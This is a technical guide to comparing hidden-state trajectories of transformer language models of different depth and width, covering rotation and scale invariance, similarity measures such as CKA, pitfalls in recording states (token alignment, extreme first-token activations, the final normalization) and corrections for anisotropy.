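# Comparing hidden-state trajectories across models of different depth and width

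## What a hidden-state trajectory is, and what it means for two to have the same shape

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through a series of layers. After each layer, the network represents the input as a vector, a list of numbers called a hidden state. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have one hidden state per layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word) in the text. The token "bank" in a sentence has one vector before the first layer, another after it, and so on up to the last layer. This sequence of vectors is the token's hidden-state trajectory. Researchers compare trajectories to learn whether networks of different sizes process the same text in similar ways, and several have reported that the trajectories share a shape. What they mean by this depends on how they define a trajectory and which differences they ignore.

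The size of a trajectory depends on the network's depth L, the number of layers, and its width d, the number of coordinates in a hidden state. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, examined three language models, including GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28. If the trajectory includes the embedding, the vector that a network looks up for a token before any layer acts, each token has 13 vectors of 768 coordinates in GPT-2 Small and 29 vectors of 1,536 coordinates in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

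A transformer layer does not replace the hidden state. It adds to it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + Δ(l)

Here Δ(l) is the output of layer l, the sum of an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part (the MLP), which transforms the token's own vector. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues, 2026) writes the update in this form. The final state is therefore the embedding plus everything the layers added. This running sum is called the residual stream, and *Curved Inference* (2025) describes a token's trajectory as this sum. Within one network, subtracting one state from another is meaningful because h(5) − h(4) is what layer 4 contributed.

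### Why hidden states from two networks cannot be subtracted

A vector of 768 numbers can't be subtracted from a vector of 1,536 numbers. Padding the shorter one with zeros makes the subtraction possible but not meaningful, because the coordinates are largely arbitrary. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this in *SliceGPT* for transformers that normalize with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length before each block uses it. One can multiply the embedding table and every matrix that writes to the residual stream by a rotation Q, and every matrix that takes input from the stream by the inverse of Q. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so the normalization works as before. Each block receives the same input as before, its output enters the stream rotated, and the output head undoes the rotation at the end. This changes every hidden state but leaves the predictions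 identical. In two dimensions, for example, a quarter turn sends the state (3, 4) to (−4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, but their difference, (7, 1), has length 7.1, even though the two networks compute the same function.

Qwen2.5 uses RMSNorm, but GPT-2 uses the older LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the coordinates and so gives the direction (1, 1, …, 1) a special role. Ashkboos and colleagues fold that subtraction into the neighboring weight matrices, and their theorem then holds for the rewritten network. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) restates this qualification. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, adds the condition that the same rotation must apply to the embeddings, all layers and the output head. Such a rotation preserves the step lengths and turning angles along a token's path. Rotating each layer's states separately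 would not preserve them, though it would preserve the distances among inputs within a layer.

Scale is arbitrary in much the same way. Doubling the embeddings and everything the layers write would have almost no effect, because the normalization divides out the factor before any block or the output head uses the vector. The only difference comes from a tiny constant that implementations add for numerical safety. A step of length 10 in one model may therefore be equivalent to a step of length 20 in another.

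The remaining difference is the number of steps, 12 in GPT-2 Small and 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. One can pair layers by relative depth, so that layer 6 of GPT-2 Small goes with layer 14 of Qwen, or by index, so that 6 goes with 6 and sixteen of Qwen's layers have no partner. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) connects this choice to what extra layers do. It finds that the average update shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to depth, which fits deeper networks following a similar path in smaller steps. If they instead built new features on top of those that shallower networks already have, their early layers should match at equal index.

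### Token path, representation path and depth profile

The literature uses "trajectory" for three different objects, and a claim about one does not carry over to the others.

A **token path** is one token's sequence of vectors, as defined above. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed the last token of 1,000 text samples through Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded twice per layer, which gave 64 points of 4,096 coordinates each, and found a curved path after projecting the points onto a few main directions. Others build the path from several tokens. Pandey and colleagues average over all tokens of a prompt, while *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) gives each vocabulary entry a path assembled from the positions where that entry comes next. Saying that two token paths have the same shape might mean that "bank" turns by the same angles, at the same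 fractions of depth, in GPT-2 Small and in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Such a comparison doesn't require shared coordinates as long as each path is measured against reference points in its own model. In *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) compared intermediate states with their own final state and with final states from other contexts. In all six models they studied, the state's own final state became a better match than the average alternative early on, but many individual alternatives stayed closer.

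In a **representation path**, each point is a table of one layer's hidden states for n inputs, with n rows and d columns. Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, measure how far apart two layers are given all the inputs, rather than how far apart two inputs are within a layer. For their main distance, they compute the inner products between every pair of inputs in each layer, center the resulting n × n table, scale it to unit size, and take the angle between the two layers' tables (the arccosine of CKA, a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1). The size of these tables doesn't depend on the network's width, so with 1,000 inputs, GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-1.5B both yield 1,000 × 1,000 tables. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) likewise compares networks with different numbers of neurons through their responses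 to a shared set of inputs. For representation paths, "same shape" would mean that, at matching depths, both networks arrange the inputs in the same way relative to one another.

Lange and colleagues report something close to this for image classifiers. Residual networks, which add each layer's output to a running state as transformers do, gave nearly overlapping curves across various widths and depths when each layer's position was measured as a fraction of its network's depth. VGG networks, which lack the running state, did not, and their progress depended much more on absolute depth. The overlap is weaker evidence than the phrase "same trajectory" suggests, because the curves plot only each layer's distances from the input pixels and from the correct labels, along with angles between steps. Two layers can match on both distances and still be far from each other, just as two towns on opposite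 sides of a highway can be equally far from both of its ends.

A **depth profile** is a single number per layer, plotted against depth. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, use two such numbers, chosen because coordinates and scales differ across networks. One measures how far a document's average hidden state lies from that of other documents, relative to the spread within the document. The other is the effective number of directions in which the document's tokens vary. Eight trained models, with 28 to 48 layers and widths from 1,536 to 5,120, were close together on both measures. In the later half of their depth, they scattered around their common mean by a factor of about 1.2 (0.085 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), compared with factors of roughly 2 to 25 for groups of untrained networks. Models can be less alike on a different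 measure. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) examined how similar a model's layers are to one another and found a pattern that suggests this similarity depends on each model family's design and training, not on parameter count alone.

A toy case shows how the three differ. It has three inputs with one coordinate each, at positions 0, 1 and 2, and three single-layer networks.

| Network | Layer adds | Positions afterwards | Step lengths | Distances 1–2, 2–3, 1–3 |
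|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 2 |
| B | 3, 3, −3 | 3, 4, −1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 5, 4 |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 2 |

Networks A and B have the same profile of step lengths, and in both, each input individually travels a straight segment of length 3. Their representation paths differ because B moves the third input away from the others. Networks A and C keep the inputs in the same arrangement throughout, so their representation paths match exactly, even though every input moves in A and none moves in C. Token paths can also differ when their step-length profiles match. Four steps of length 1 can run in a straight line and end 4 units from the start, or trace a square and end where they began.

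Song and colleagues found something similar in a real network, Pythia-1.4B, a language model with public snapshots from throughout its training. Before the first training step, its later layers already fell in the region of the diagram where trained models settle, so a comparison based on position alone would have counted the untrained network as a match. They argue that the untrained network was only passing through that region. To tell the two cases apart, they measure how strongly one layer's movement across the diagram carries over into the next. The coefficient is about 0.29 in untrained networks and about 0 in trained ones.

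### What a comparison ignores

A usable comparison has to ignore some differences, such as the arbitrary rotation. A measure is invariant to a change if applying that change to the hidden states doesn't alter the measure's value. The table lists four common changes, where X is the n × d matrix of one layer's hidden states.

| Change | X becomes | What survives | What the measure discards |
|---|---|---|---|
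| Shift | X with one vector b added to every row | differences between inputs | where the inputs lie as a group |
| Rotation (or reflection) | XR, with R orthogonal | lengths, distances, angles | which coordinate carries which pattern |
| Uniform scaling | αX | angles, ratios of distances | overall size |
| Invertible linear map | XA, with A any invertible matrix | what a linear readout could extract | relative sizes of directions, and with them distances and angles |

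Whether two trajectories have the same shape can depend on whether the change applies once to a whole network or separately at each layer. Fernando and Guitchounts found that hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B grow in magnitude with depth. Using one scale factor for the entire path preserves that growth, while using a separate factor for each layer erases it. A separate shift for each layer makes networks A and C above indistinguishable. The CKA-based distance allows all of these changes at every layer, so it can support claims about how inputs are arranged but not about how far tokens move.

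The main dispute is over the last row. The argument for ignoring every invertible linear map is that a following linear layer could undo it, leaving the network's behavior unchanged. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue against this in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They prove that once the width reaches the number of inputs, a measure with this invariance gives the same score to every representation of full rank. With 500 inputs, this applies to both GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the measure would score either the same as random numbers. With 1,000 inputs, it still applies to Qwen2.5-1.5B. They also point out that training is sensitive to invertible linear maps, and that networks trained from different starting points develop similar large principal components (the directions along which inputs vary most), which a measure with full linear invariance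 ignores. A measure that ignores both rotation and the rescaling of individual coordinates also ignores every invertible linear map, so allowing individual rescaling is not a safe compromise.

For transformers, the rotation theorem is a further reason to align trajectories with rotations rather than general linear maps. Normalization divides by length, which rotations preserve and general linear maps do not, so the architecture is symmetric under rotations but not under general linear maps. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) offers some empirical support, finding that a rotation aligned separately trained image networks well. Those networks shared one architecture, so the result doesn't show how far this extends to networks of different width.

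### The order of decisions

Comparing two trajectories takes six decisions, and each one limits what the later ones can detect.

1. **What to record.** Pandey and colleagues average over a prompt's tokens and report that the cosine similarity between neighboring layers dips in the last quarter of depth. Fernando and Guitchounts take the last token, twice per layer, and report that it rises with depth. The models differ as well, so nobody can say from these two results whether the networks disagree or the recordings do.
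2. **What to subtract or rescale.** *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, treats this as a step of its own, because many measures assume properties that raw hidden states lack. Subtract each layer's mean in network A and its steps of length 3 shrink to 0.
3. **How to score the similarity of two layers.** The score should ignore only what the claim can afford to lose.
4. **How to match layers,** by relative depth, by index, or by a search for the best partner.
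5. **How to measure the path,** for instance by its length or its turning angles.
6. **What to compare with chance.** Pandey and colleagues use untrained networks, shuffled layer orders and shuffled category labels. (One figure caption in their paper attributes a ratio to "mock data", which leaves it unclear how many of their numbers come from real hidden states.)

Anyone making such a comparison should write the claim down before making any of these decisions, because there are enough choices to produce opposite answers. Chakrabarti and colleagues compared the same words in literal and metaphorical sentences. One of their measures, an entropy of the energy in the layers' updates, was lower for metaphors in GPT-2 Medium with 10 sentence pairs (p = 0.003) and higher with 25 pairs (p = 0.002). Another, which is defined to ignore the overall size of the updates, was higher for metaphors in all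 five models they tested. They place that effect at "early-to-mid" relative depth in every model, but the range is 17–67% in GPT-2 Small and 0–33% in GPT-2 Large, and the ranges for all five models overlap only at 21–33%. Whether this counts as agreement depends on how much the ranges may differ, which "early-to-mid" does not specify.

A testable claim might be that, across 1,000 sentences, the last token's layer-to-layer cosine similarity is lowest at relative depths that differ by less than 0.1 between GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and that untrained copies of the two models agree less closely. This claim specifies the object, the inputs, the tolerance and the comparison with chance. The tolerance can't be much tighter because one layer of GPT-2 Small covers 0.083 of its depth.

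## Recording hidden states that can be compared

The first step in comparing two networks is to run the same texts through both and save the hidden-state vectors. Mistakes at this stage rarely cause an error message, because the tables still have the right dimensions and every measure still returns a number. But that number may result from how the vectors were recorded rather than from the networks themselves.

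### The same inputs in the same rows

A given row must correspond to the same input in every layer's table, in both models. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this for pairs of base and reasoning-trained models by stacking the vectors from the same non-padding token positions of all its texts. The number and order of rows stayed fixed while the widths varied. The procedure also works for networks of different size. *LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training a small model to imitate a larger one, compared Qwen3-1.7B-Base (28 layers, width 2,048) with Qwen3-4B (36 layers, width 2,560). It sampled token positions once from 200 texts of up to 512 tokens and used those positions for every layer of both models.

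CKA can be wrong when two networks' files list the same inputs in different orders. With a single coordinate, CKA is the squared correlation between the columns, so it is 1 if both networks place three inputs at positions 0, 1 and 5. If the second network's file lists the third input first, its rows hold 5, 0 and 1, and CKA falls to 0.25. A profile of step lengths averaged over inputs would not change, so a normal-looking profile is no evidence that the rows match. Software that sorts texts by length, or skips a text that failed in one model, can produce this error. Saving an identifier with each row makes it easy to catch.

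The text must also match. Some tokenizers add a marker at the start, and a chat template adds words that a model run without it never processes. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so long texts should be cut at a fixed character before tokenization, or each model's software may cut them in a different place. Both models also have to process a given text instead of generating their own continuations, because after the first differing word their hidden states no longer come from the same input. Yang and colleagues used texts sampled during the small model's training and ran both models on them.

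### When tokenizers split text differently

Neither study had to deal with mismatched tokenizers, because Lee and colleagues compared models built from the same pretrained weights and all of Yang and colleagues' pairs share a tokenizer. GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 use different tokenizers. If one tokenizer keeps "trajectories" whole and the other splits it into "traject" and "ories", the tokens after that word are numbered differently in the two models, and pairing them by number compares different words.

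One solution is to record the hidden state at the last token of each word, which gives one row per word. In a model that processes text from left to right, this is the first state that can depend on the whole word, so both networks have processed the same characters by then. The early layers remain hard to compare because one network starts from an embedding of the whole word while the other has to combine pieces, so a low similarity score in those layers may come from the tokenizers.

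Recording only the last token of each text is simpler, but it gives only one row per text, and with fewer rows some scores rise even for unrelated networks. The network predicts the next token from the last token's state, so in the late layers that state depends heavily on the predicted token. After the same sentence, two networks with different tokenizers may predict different tokens, such as "trajectories" and "traject".

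Averaging hidden states over a text avoids the need to match tokens between models, but the tokenizer still affects the average, since a word split into three tokens counts three times. Averaging within each word first and then over words gives each word equal weight. Averaging can also cancel movement, which is a harder problem. If one token's state moves by +3 and another's by −3, their average doesn't change. The average's path can therefore be short even when every token's path is long, so claims about how far token states move require measuring individual tokens. In a left-to-right model, the average also mixes early tokens, whose states depend on only a few words, with late tokens, whose states depend on nearly the whole text.

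### How one token can dominate an average

Hidden states differ greatly in magnitude from token to token. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (Du and Ma, 2026) measured this in T5-small, a six-layer text encoder. At layer 5, the median token's coordinates had a root-mean-square size of about 66. The 99th percentile was about 1,686, or 25 times as large.

Suppose that in the five-token prompt "The bank raised its rates", "The" has the state (25, 0) and each of the other four tokens has the state (0, 1). The average is (5, 0.8). In a second five-token prompt, "The" has the same state but the other four tokens each have the state (0, −1), so the average is (5, −0.8). The cosine similarity of the two averages is 0.95. Without the first token, it would be −1, the lowest possible value.

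An extreme token affects the average less in a longer prompt. If each prompt had 99 ordinary tokens instead of four, the cosine would be −0.88. But when texts vary in length, the extreme token affects some averages more than others. In a left-to-right model, the first token's state doesn't depend on the rest of the text, so it is the same in every prompt that begins with "The". It contributes 5 to the first coordinate of the average in a five-token prompt, 2.5 in a ten-token prompt and 1.25 in a twenty-token prompt, so the averages differ mainly by prompt length. Two networks that both have an extreme first token would therefore arrange the texts' averages in the same way, no matter how differently they process the words. Many language models have extreme values at the first token, an example of what researchers call massive activations.

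Leaving out the first token, or scaling each token's hidden state to unit length before averaging, removes this effect. Leaving out special tokens is not always enough. In Du and Ma's T5 measurements at layer 5, the end-of-text token held 0.36% of the squared magnitude at valid positions, and padding held 3.18% of the total for the padded input, so most of the magnitude was in ordinary tokens. It is safest to plot hidden-state length against token position for each layer in both models before deciding whether to average. Recording only the last token avoids the problem unless that token's hidden state is extreme in length.

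### Where in the block to record

Each block in GPT-2 or Qwen2.5 adds an attention output and then an MLP output to the running vector, computing each from a normalized copy of that vector. Researchers usually record the running vector after the second addition. The next block takes this vector as its input, so recording before every block gives the same vectors as recording after every block, except that the first method misses the vector after the last block and the second misses the embedding.

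Recording the normalized copy gives a different object. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* writes LayerNorm as follows:

LayerNorm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − μ) / σ + b

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own coordinates, γ is a learned gain for each coordinate, b is a learned shift, and ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) gives this formula for the final normalization, but the normalizations inside GPT-2's blocks have the same form. RMSNorm drops μ and b and divides by the root mean square. Either way, normalization removes any growth in length along the path. Each layer also has its own gains, so the difference between two normalized copies no longer equals the block's contribution.

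"Layer 15" can refer to different vectors in different papers. Lee and colleagues recorded 11 points in each layer, including the normalized inputs to attention and the MLP and the outputs of both before the addition, but not the running vector. Those points suit their question of how the parts of a model's computation resemble one another, but overlaying their layer profiles on a trajectory of running vectors would compare different quantities. Architecture can cause the same mismatch. BERT, an older text encoder, normalizes after each addition, so its block outputs are already normalized, while GPT-2's are not.

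### The final normalization and the false jump

GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 normalize the hidden state once more after the last block, before the output head turns it into scores for the next token. Some software returns a list of hidden states in which only the last entry has had this final normalization.

Recording the final state after LayerNorm can change a path substantially. Suppose a token in GPT-2 Small has a state of length 300 after block 11, and block 12 adds 20 in the same direction. The true last step has length 20. If the coordinates average zero and all gains are 1, LayerNorm brings the final state to length √768, about 27.7. The recorded step then has length 272 and points in the opposite direction. Unequal gains also change the state's direction. Apart from scaling, gains of 2 and 0.5 turn (3, 4) into (6, 2). The cosine between these vectors is 0.82, even though no block has changed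 the state.

When the software does this to both networks, both profiles jump at the last layer, and the networks appear to share a feature that is an artifact of the recording. When it does this to only one network, two matching paths appear to separate at the last layer.

Du and Ma traced an apparent finding of their own to this cause. They had passed the hidden states of T5-small to a decoder built for its final, normalized states, and counted how many of the original tokens the decoder recovered. Recovery dipped at layer 5, as if information about the words had disappeared and then returned. In a follow-up on 128 further texts, the decoder recovered 78.82% of tokens from the raw layer-5 states and 100.00% after they applied the final normalization, a gain of 21.18 percentage points (95% interval 20.66 to 21.71). Normalization also raised recovery from the output of block 6, from 61.77%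 to 100.00%. Dividing each token's state by its own size gave 99.97% recovery, while rescaling all tokens' states by one common factor lowered recovery at layer 5 to 64.90%. Their earlier plot also showed the final output twice, as if it were two depths, which would add a last step of length zero to a trajectory.

The jump is clearer in GPT-2. Recovery here means that the output head, applied directly to a layer's state, ranks the actual next token first. The first two rows below are Du and Ma's measurements, and the third combines them to match the states the software returns.

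| States used | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raw | 22.54% | 20.96% | 12.49% |
| All with the final normalization | 25.94% | 32.27% | 38.58% |
| As returned: 10 and 11 raw, 12 normalized | 22.54% | 20.96% | 38.58% |

The same network shows a decline, a steady rise of about 6 points per layer, or a sudden jump of nearly 18 points. The length of a token's state can't explain the difference. The head is linear and has no bias, so doubling a state doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The change must come from the parts of LayerNorm that alter direction, so comparing angles instead of lengths doesn't avoid the error. Du and Ma describe the follow-up as exploratory, and it measures readable tokens, not path lengths, in two small models. But the arithmetic behind the error holds for any model with a final normalization.

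The documentation is the first place to check whether the last recorded state is normalized, but it may not give a clear answer. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs* page for the widely used Transformers library, the last recorded state may differ from the separately returned "last hidden state" because some models normalize or otherwise process the latter. Even if the two are equal, they are not necessarily raw, since Du and Ma found them exactly equal in T5-small and GPT-2, where both were normalized. In a forum thread, *Last layer hidden state*, a GPT-2 user with 13 recorded states asks whether the last comes before or after the normalization. Modular's library avoids the ambiguity by offering "all" and "all_normalized" as separate options.

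A few lines of code can test whether the last entry of the list is already normalized. A hook, a function that copies a vector while the network runs, can capture the input to the final normalization. If normalizing that copy by hand reproduces the last entry, then it is, and the raw copy should replace it in the trajectory. In Du and Ma's check, the normalized copy matched the last entry for every sequence.

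The normalized final state is still worth saving separately. Yang and colleagues match their two models at this state because both output heads take it as input, so it is a sensible place to compare what networks are about to predict. Applying the final normalization to every layer is a weaker remedy, since its gains were fitted to the last layer. In GPT-2, doing so lowered recovery at layer 5 from 11.64% to 7.15%.

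### The embedding as layer 0

The embedding should count as layer 0, because without it the path lacks its first step. Hugging Face's list of hidden states follows this convention for models with an embedding layer, so entry 6 is the output of the sixth block. Papers and code often number the blocks from zero instead. Lee and colleagues do this, so their layers 13–18 are entries 14–19 in that list. An unnoticed shift of one layer moves every point by 0.036 of the depth in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and by more than twice as much in GPT-2 Small.

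Layer 0 needs care in comparisons between inputs. If every text ends in a period and each row holds the last token's hidden state, Qwen2.5 has the same embedding in every row. After centering, the table contains only zeros and CKA is undefined. GPT-2 adds a position vector to its embeddings, so its rows would differ, but only according to how many tokens come before the period. In this situation, layer 0 belongs in the trajectory but not in the similarity scores.

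### Record sheet

Each model has its own sheet, and the two sheets should agree on texts, rows, recording point and last state. They should also list the number format, because 16-bit formats round large values coarsely. For example, bfloat16 stores numbers near 3,000 in steps of 16, so rounding can erase a small update. Du and Ma saw no change in recovery when they ran T5 in another 16-bit format, but they tried only eight texts.

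| Item | What to enter | Example: GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software | Checkpoint, library version, number format | gpt2, Transformers 5.10.2, 32-bit |
| Texts | Number, source, identifiers in row order | 1,000 sentences, identifiers saved |
| Additions and cuts | Start markers, templates, padding, maximum length | No markers; padding excluded; cut at 2,000 characters |
| Rows | Word ends, last token or average; tokens left out | Last token of each sentence |
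| Token lengths | Median and largest at each layer | Saved as a plot |
| Recording point | Position within the block | Running vector after each block |
| Last state | Raw or normalized, and how you checked | Raw, captured by a hook |
| Layers | Number of states, width, what index 0 means | 13 states, width 768, 0 = embedding |

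## Correcting for a direction that all hidden states share

In many language models, the hidden states of unrelated texts point in nearly the same direction, so any two of them look similar. This can make comparisons between models misleading even when the states were recorded correctly. Researchers call this anisotropy, but they use the word for two conditions that need different corrections. The states may share a large common mean, so that they all lie far from the origin, or most of their variance may lie along a few directions, wherever their mean is.

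In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured both in 21 language models. The figures below come from the layer in each model where its languages appeared to mix most.

| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Directions needed for 98% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
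| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have hidden states of 4,096 coordinates, with the same average cosine similarity between them. But nearly all the variance lies in two directions in Qwen3-8B, while in OPT-6.7B it is spread across thousands. Subtracting the mean from Qwen3-8B's hidden states would still leave nearly all their variance in those two directions.

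### What the average cosine measures

The usual measure of anisotropy, from Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), is the average cosine similarity between the states of randomly chosen words in different contexts. A value of 0 means the states favor no common direction, and a value near 1 means they all point in nearly the same direction. In GPT-2, Ethayarajh found values of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in layer 12, though the layer 12 value may come from states recorded after the final normalization.

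A worked example with 768-coordinate vectors, the width used in GPT-2 Small, shows where such values come from. In every vector, the first coordinate is 30, and the other 767 are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The inner product of any two vectors is about 30 × 30 = 900, because the products of the other coordinates average out to 0. Each vector has a squared length of about 900 + 767 = 1,667, so the cosine is about 900/1,667 = 0.54. Subtracting the mean vector sets the first coordinate to 0, and the cosine falls to about 0, give or take 0.04.

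If the first coordinate instead varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 30, that direction holds 900/1,667, or 54%, of the variance, yet the average cosine is 0 because positive and negative products cancel. *IsoScore* (2021) raises this objection: once the data have a mean of zero, the average cosine indicates perfect isotropy however unevenly the variance is spread. This is because, when every state has length 1, the average cosine over all pairs (counting each state with itself) equals the squared length of the mean state, so it measures the mean and hardly reflects how the variance is spread.

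Counting the directions needed to reach a given share of the variance can also miss a dominant direction. In the second cloud, one direction holds more than half of the variance, but reaching 98% still takes 735 of the 768 directions. OPT-6.7B's count of 3,477 therefore doesn't rule out a dominant direction.

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, measure the mean directly:

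R = ‖m‖ / √(average of ‖h‖²)

Here m is the mean state and R² is the share of the total squared length that the mean accounts for. In the first example, R² is 0.54, the same as the average cosine, because all the vectors have nearly equal length. Cao and colleagues followed R through the training of Qwen3-0.6B and found that it generally grew, most clearly in the early and middle layers. Two models can therefore differ in R because one was trained more. In the input to a late feed-forward sublayer, the mean had a cosine of about 0.99 with the leading direction of the uncentered data, so principal component analysis without centering may just find the mean.

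### Whether all transformers have it

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested an older explanation, that training pushes the vectors of rare vocabulary items in one direction and this shifts the hidden states in the rest of the network. If so, models that work with characters or bytes should be largely free of anisotropy, but they were not, and neither were speech models, in which every layer had an average cosine of at least 0.2. Godey et al. also passed random inputs through an untrained block with BERT's starting weights, and the outputs were slightly more alike than the inputs. "Inherent" is too strong for their own results, because one vision transformer, MiT, appeared isotropic and another, ViT, had low average cosines in all its layers. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*,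 also dispute the claim for language models, with the larger Pythia models as isotropic counterexamples.

Holmström and colleagues did not include Pythia, so the newer measurements don't settle this. They do show that strong anisotropy is common in recent models. At the chosen layer, the average cosine was between 0.86 and 0.99 in all 21 models, which include the Qwen3 family and SmolLM3. Strong anisotropy also occurs outside transformers. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examined Mamba, which carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. For ten unrelated sentences, the final internal states had an average cosine of 0.9999, compared with 0.453 for averages of the same network's token outputs. The amount of anisotropy thus depends on the model and on what one records from it, so it is safest to measure it at every layer of both networks.

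### Subtracting the mean, or subtracting the average cosine

Centering means averaging a layer's states over all inputs and subtracting that average from each state. Ethayarajh corrects the similarity score instead of the states. He computes the average cosine similarity between random pairs of states in each layer and subtracts this baseline from the layer's score.

The two corrections agree for unrelated inputs but not for related ones. Suppose two vectors from the first example have a cosine of 0.5 in their 767 varying coordinates, and at a later layer the fixed coordinate has grown from 30 to 60 while nothing else has changed.

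| Score | Unrelated pair, at 30 | Related pair, at 30 | Unrelated pair, at 60 | Related pair, at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Minus the average cosine | 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.09 |
| After centering | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Subtracting the average cosine (the baseline) gives unrelated pairs a score of 0, but it also limits the corrected score to at most 1 minus the baseline, so the related pair appears to become less similar between the two layers. Ethayarajh found that GPT-2's states for the same word in different sentences are almost maximally context-specific in the last layer. But the baseline there is close to 1, so the corrected similarity had to be close to 0 however similar the states were. Dividing the corrected score by 1 minus the baseline restores 0.50 at both layers in this example, but only because all the vectors have about the same length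 and the shared part is constant.

Centering is the better default, but it discards the group's mean, and a state's relation to the common direction can carry information. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* ranked vocabulary entries in Pythia-160M by their cosine to the mean direction and found that the ranking largely persisted through the network (rank correlation 0.76 between the first and last states). Saving the means alongside the centered states allows these cosines to be computed later.

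The mean also has to come from enough inputs. Centered vectors sum to zero, so two always have a cosine of −1, and ten of equal norm have an average pairwise cosine of −0.11. Tokens with extreme values can distort the mean. If one state in a hundred has a value of 2,500 in a coordinate where the rest have 0, the mean there is 25, and subtracting it gives the other 99 states a shared −25. Centering then creates a common direction instead of removing one. Excluding such tokens from the mean avoids this.

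CKA doesn't need the correction because it already includes centering. Holmström and colleagues attribute CKA's narrow range in their models (0.58 to 0.73) to the shared direction, but concentrated variance is a more plausible explanation, since CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. Scores based on nearest neighbors may also change little after centering, because a constant shift raises all cosines by similar amounts and mostly preserves their order. When Holmström and colleagues centered the states before computing such a score, it changed by only 0.003 on average.

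### Removing the top directions

Centering does nothing about a stretched cloud. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed a further step for word vectors, the fixed vectors that older systems assigned to each word:

1. Subtract the mean from every vector.
2. Find the principal components u₁, u₂, … of the centered vectors.
3. Remove each vector's part along the first D of them: v′ = ṽ − Σ (uᵢ·ṽ) uᵢ, where ṽ is the centered vector.

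Mu and Viswanath suggest setting D to about one hundredth of the width, which would be 8 for GPT-2 Small and 15 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In step 3, their formula takes the inner product with the original vector v, while *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) takes it with the centered vector, as above. Using v subtracts an extra constant vector from every word vector. This leaves the distances between words the same, but the mean is no longer zero and the cosines change. If the mean lies along a top component, as it may in language models, using v partly undoes the centering.

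The procedure worked for Mu and Viswanath's purpose, improving agreement with human similarity ratings in 13 of 14 tests across two well-known sets of word vectors and seven collections of ratings. However, the first two components it removed tracked how frequent a word is, which is a real property of language that two models could represent in the same way.

Removing the top components is riskier in a trajectory comparison, because the networks may agree in those components. Kornblith and colleagues argued that networks trained from different starting points tend to share their large principal components. Removing these can therefore hide real agreement, though keeping them can hide what the smaller components contain. Holmström and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of ten languages a hidden state came from. In the layers of Qwen3 where two components held 98% of the variance,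 the classifier did no better than chance with those two components but reached 96–99% accuracy with the remaining 2% of the variance. A similarity score dominated by the two large components would miss any difference in how two such networks represent language. It makes sense to report scores both with and without the top components, since each can miss what the other detects.

Removing the same number of components from both models also treats them unequally. One hundredth of the width is 41 components in both Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B. In the layers measured above, removing that many would eliminate more than 98% of Qwen3-8B's variance but less than 98% of OPT-6.7B's, possibly much less. Reporting the share of variance removed at each layer shows this difference.

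### Whitening

Full whitening, the strongest correction, rotates and rescales the centered cloud so that all directions are uncorrelated and have variance 1. If C is the covariance matrix of the centered table X̃, the whitened table is X̃C^(−1/2). A direction with variance 900 shrinks by a factor of 30, and one with variance 0.01 grows by a factor of 10. If the low-variance direction contains mostly rounding error, that error now counts as much as the strongest signal. In the first worked example, whitening is undefined because the fixed coordinate has no variance and the formula would divide by zero.

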